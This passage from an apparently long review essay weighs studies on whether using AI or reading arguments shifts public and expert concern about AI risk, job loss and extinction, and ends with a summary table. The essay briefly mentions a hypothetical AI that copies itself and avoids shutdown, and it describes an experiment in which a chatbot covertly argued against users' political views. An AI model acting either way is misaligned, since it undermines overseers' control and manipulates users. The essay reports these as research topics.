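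People also expect more of AI than they did in 2023, so a stronger model will not necessarily surprise them more. An agent can act on a user's files and accounts, so it has more opportunities to do something disturbing than a chatbot that only writes text. A trial with agents could therefore find more alarm than the earlier trials did, but that result alone would not show whether the agent's abilities or its mistakes caused the alarm.

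Haslberger and colleagues suggest combining hands-on experience like that in their study with written information that conflicts with it. Such a trial would resemble the situation of someone who has read about AI catastrophe and then finds a chatbot helpful. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government*, an article about their study, warns that people may see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

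### People who use AI often

Surveys can include people who have used recent models for months, which no trial has done. But survey respondents choose how much to use AI, and those who distrust it may avoid it. Frequent users could therefore be more positive than other people even if using AI changes nobody's opinion.

*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations with AI. In 17,004 of them, users discussed AI's effect on work, and the paper rated their optimism from 1 to 5. About 63% of these conversations were rated 4 or 5, and only 2% were rated 1 or 2. But the data could not include people who think AI will ruin their careers and refuse to use it.

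People can also be both enthusiastic and worried about AI. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), 77% of respondents said they were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% said they were worried about the potential risks, so at least 47% must have said both. When respondents weighed harms against benefits on a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 56.7, slightly on the side of benefits. A trial that measured only enthusiasm could miss an increase in worry.

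The strongest evidence that frequent users are more worried concerns their jobs. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. It asked them how likely they were, from 0% to 100%, to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Workers who used generative AI at work gave an average of 25%, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among users, 10% put the chance above 50%.

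People who used AI more were more worried. An extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 points higher, even among people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Nearly half of the less worried users used AI for help with writing, compared with about a third of the more worried users, who were more likely to use it for programming or mathematics.

Hartley and colleagues think workers learn from experience how much of their job AI could do. If they are right, using AI can make people more worried about a harm they haven't suffered. The researchers found no significant effect of generative AI on job postings or layoffs in the occupations most exposed to it, so widespread job losses are unlikely to explain the fear. The doctor in the vaccination example grows calmer with each injection that does no harm, whereas a programmer may grow more worried each time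 they see AI write good code, because each success is evidence that AI could do their job.

But the survey can't show that using AI caused the worry. People who already fear for their jobs may practise with AI to try to keep them. Hartley and colleagues mention that companies increasingly consider employees' use of AI in performance reviews, and that some workers suspect they are training their replacements. Someone working at such a company might use AI more and worry more without having learned anything from using it.

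The difference between users and non-users is especially hard to interpret. The typical user spent five hours a week with generative AI, which at 3.2 points per ten hours accounts for only 1.6 of the 7 points. The first few hours might have an unusually large effect, but much of the remaining difference could come from differences between people who take up AI and people who don't. The survey also asked non-users the question only in March 2026, whereas it had been asking users for a year. Unless the comparison uses only that month's answers, some of the difference could reflect changes over time.

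The British trial found no such increase in fear. Half an hour with ChatGPT reduced the share of people who expected software, AI or a robot to replace them by an estimated 2.7 points, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 2 points. Both results could be right, since the British trial tested 28 minutes with a 2023 model and the American result concerns months of work with later ones. Using AI may also have little effect on job fears, and the American users may have been more worried for other reasons. A trial could help decide between these explanations by giving a random half of a company's programmers an AI agent for three months and asking all of them about their jobs before and after.

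Fear of losing a job is also very different from fear of extinction, and someone could reasonably expect AI to do the work of programmers without expecting it to take over the world. Concern about AI doesn't always make people want it controlled. In a survey of Danish firms, those with extensive experience of AI were more likely than others to express concern about it, but also more likely to oppose regulating it.

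## Trials of spoken and written arguments

Testing the claim that chatbots change minds more than essays do requires measuring the effect of arguments as well as that of hands-on use. Several teams have tested arguments presented in talks, headlines, news articles and long debates. Most found a modest rise in concern among the general public and very little change among people who already know the subject well.

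### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued in a 13-minute talk at Harvard that advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

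The 89 people who answered both surveys put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, at an average of 50.5% beforehand and 56.9% afterwards. Fifty-four gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and in the middle of the scale a move of one range counts as 20 points, so the average rise of about 6 points comes from a minority whose answers changed a lot.

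The average rose much less among people who were more familiar with the subject beforehand. It rose by 12 points among the 15 people who had heard or read only a little about it, by 10 points among the 31 who had heard a moderate amount, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 points among the ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answers, so the fall is almost no evidence about experts in general.

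The participants had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the study had no comparison group that missed it. The speaker was one of the study's two authors. Participants may also have felt some pressure to give a higher number after an hour of hearing that AI may kill everyone, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them dropped out because the talk hadn't convinced them, the true rise was smaller.

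The link with familiarity is also uncertain, because the survey asked about familiarity only after the event. Someone whose mind the talk changed might decide in hindsight that they had known very little before it.

### Headlines, articles and single arguments

Randomly assigning what people read avoids many of these problems. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Others saw headlines about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in content but not in style.

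The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.28 is equivalent to 28 people in 100 moving up one step and the rest not changing their rating. On a ten-point version of the scale, the rise was 0.31, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

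The finding that people worried much more about present harms than about future catastrophe received more attention, and the University of Zurich emphasized it in its press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Hoes and Gilardi also found no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe made people less concerned about present harms. Both findings are compatible with the headlines having raised concern about catastrophe.

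The headlines' effect on stated probabilities is less clear. The 0.28-point rise was in answers to a question about how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" the harm, and a person can think AI capable of something without expecting it to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and added a separate question about the next ten years, but the regression results they give for that question concern present harms.

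Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news* did ask for probabilities. In April 2023, 350 Americans each read or watched one of seven news items. The average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by about 4 percentage points after the least effective items and 11 after the most effective. The most effective was a Time article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Only 50 people saw each item, so the ranking of the items is unreliable, and again there was no control group. For several items the median estimate rose much less than the mean, which suggests that a few large jumps produced part of the increase.

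A poll by AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys of researchers, suggests a smaller effect. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds with about 570 members of the American public, 500 of them in the main round. Each person estimated how likely extinction or disempowerment would be if humanity developed very advanced AI, read one short argument and answered again. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rose from 24% by about 1.3%, which presumably means percentage points.

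Even some of that rise may not have come from the arguments. One of the eleven was a dummy, presented as an explanation of how AI might threaten humanity but containing only the claim that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did. AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy" and did not check it carefully for errors, but the dummy argument is a useful precaution that the Harvard and Observatory studies lacked.

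Counterarguments also affected people's estimates. In the first round, which listed them under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments but still became more worried, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. An essay that lists objections without replying to them may leave its readers less worried than before.

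The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the post plausibly suggests that this was because the argument cited experts' estimate of around a 5% chance of extinction, and many participants had started with a higher number.

Stated probabilities and ratings also don't show whether an argument leads people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilize them, while risks to jobs and children had the most. They cite polls in which about 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but in their own surveys in five countries, people ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. Many people may therefore believe the danger is real but give it little weight when deciding what to support.

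Trippenbach and colleagues think one reason is that nobody has personally experienced an AI takeover, which is close to Elke Weber's explanation of why the public is calm about climate change. But their test compared messages with each other, so it can't show that using AI would mobilize people better.

### Experts and forecasters

Short texts seem to have a modest effect on the public and even less on specialists. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was the baseline, a Wired article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention human-level AI or extinction.

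The experts rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had much the same effect as the Wired article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer exchange of arguments, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI catastrophe and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. Over eight weeks, the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. They debated online,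 held one-to-one calls every two weeks and tried to identify events that might happen before 2030 and would change their minds. The sceptics also read a series of essays on AI risk and questioned outside experts.

The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of those six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI, not to anything the sceptics had told them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, even though their median rose.

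Each side could summarize the other's best arguments fairly well, so poor understanding does not seem to explain the deadlock. The way the sceptics were selected explains more of it. They had already been through a 2022 forecasting tournament that rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose them partly because they had still put the risk of extinction below 1%. Since one long debate had not changed their minds, another was unlikely to change them much.

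An impressive chatbot would not necessarily have changed the sceptics' minds. The median sceptic already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Dividing each group's final median risk estimate by these figures gives a risk, if powerful AI is developed, of roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. Becoming certain of powerful AI would therefore hardly have changed the typical sceptic's overall risk estimate. A chatbot could have had more effect by changing when the sceptics expected such AI. The median sceptic thought AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant thought this would happen in 2045.

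The sceptics distrusted long chains of theoretical argument but expected to respond to real demonstrations of danger, such as independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate one of the more informative questions with a sceptic who would move only from 1% to about 3.4% if the event happened, or to 0.4% if it didn't. Most people would learn of such a test by reading a report, so they would receive it as a description rather than an experience.

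### When a chatbot argues the case

When a chatbot argues about AI risk, the user gets both description and experience, which this comparison tries to separate. They read an argument, but the quality of the chatbot's replies is also evidence of what AI can do.

Most research on persuasion by chatbots concerns politics. The London School of Economics article *Chatbots can influence political views* describes three experiments in which almost 77,000 people in Britain discussed more than 700 political issues with 19 AI models. Arguments with a lot of facts and evidence changed opinions most but tended to be less accurate.

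People in such experiments have agreed to have the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary chatbot use, with 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third used an unmodified one and then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument had little effect. The paper concludes that survey experiments probably overstate how much chatbots will persuade people, because users don't have to stay for the argument. Trials of headlines and articles may overstate persuasion for the same reason, since people at home can skip an essay on extinction.

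*We've automated x-risk-pilling people* presents a chatbot built to persuade people that AI threatens human survival ("x-risk-pilling" is slang for this). Users type in their reasons for doubting the danger, and the chatbot replies. The evidence that it works is users' own ratings, with no comparison group. Many of the zero ratings seem to have come from people who already agreed with the chatbot, so a low rating might reflect prior agreement rather than a failure to persuade.

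### Why well-read people may move little

The same problem affects any trial that gives another argument to people who have read many. Daniel, an invented reader, starts at a probability of 5%. The first good essay he reads has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises his probability to 17.4%. Years later he reads a second essay, which mostly repeats the first, so its likelihood ratio is only 1.1 and his probability rises to 18.8%. He then spends an evening talking with a chatbot. That conversation has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises his probability to 25.8%.

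In a trial that tested Daniel with the second essay and the chatbot, the essay would raise his estimate by 1.4 points and the chatbot by 7, so the chatbot would appear five times as effective. But reading had raised his estimate by 13.8 points in all, about twice as much as the chatbot did. A small response to the next essay therefore doesn't show that years of reading had little effect.

Firm views may also explain why people's beliefs change little, and this explanation fits some of the evidence better. In Field's survey, 63% of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the term. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. These experts can't have absorbed the whole case for concern, but a short reading still hardly changed their views. Field suggests that experts have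 stable views of AI, either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't. A reading of under five minutes may also be too short to teach anyone an unfamiliar argument.

The Harvard results also don't fit very well with the idea that well-read people had absorbed the same arguments earlier. People arrived with similar estimates however much they had read, and after the talk the newcomers' estimates were higher than those of the well-read. If the well-read had absorbed the arguments earlier, they should have arrived with higher estimates, and the newcomers should have caught up with them. Newcomers who choose to attend such an event may already be unusually worried. The well-read may also know replies to Soares's arguments that the newcomers had not heard, or the newcomers' alarm may have faded in the following weeks, when nobody surveyed them.

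### Arguments beside hands-on use

Only the experiment with an algorithmic boss tested both experience and text. Text had the larger effect on people's views, but the questions were about AI in public policy, not catastrophe.

All the other comparisons are indirect, because the studies had different teams, participants and questions. The closest match is between the British trial of ChatGPT and Hoes and Gilardi's trial of headlines, since both were large, randomized and used five-point scales. Answers to the five-point questions in Field's survey had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.3. If answers in Hoes and Gilardi's trial varied as much, the headlines raised participants' ratings by roughly 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. In the British trial, the ten-point fall in agreement is about 0.26 standard deviations if attitudes follow a bell curve. On this rough calculation, half an hour with ChatGPT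 lowered concern about as much as five headlines raised it.

The table gives the main result of each study. "Points" are percentage points unless it names a scale.

| Study | What people did | Sample | Outcome | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hands-on use** | | | | | |
| Haslberger and colleagues | Three work tasks with ChatGPT | 1,041 British adults, randomized | Agreement that AI seriously threatens humanity | Down | 10.2 points |
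| Schmidt and colleagues | One short conversation | 220 people, randomized | Fear of AI in abstract or speculative areas | No clear change | Too small to detect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | At least ten minutes of chat | 402 US residents, randomized | Attitudes to AI, including fear of a takeover | No significant change | Known only from a secondhand summary |
| **Arguments** | | | | | |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Read five headlines about catastrophe | 7,800 Americans in two of the three experiments, randomized | Rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe | Up | 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale |
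| Field | Read one short text | 111 AI experts, randomized | Agreement with nine statements about AI | No significant change | Slight rise in concern |
| AI Impacts | Read one short argument | 500 Americans in the main round, with a dummy argument | Stated conditional risk | Up | About 1.3 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Read or watched one news item | 350 Americans, no control group | Stated probability of extinction | Up | 4 to 11 points |
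| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Attended an hour-long event | 89 volunteers, no control group | Stated probability of extinction or disempowerment | Up | 6.4 points; 12 among those with little familiarity |
| Rosenberg and colleagues | Debated for eight weeks | 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people, no control group | Median stated probability of catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics up, concerned group down | 0.02 and 5 points |
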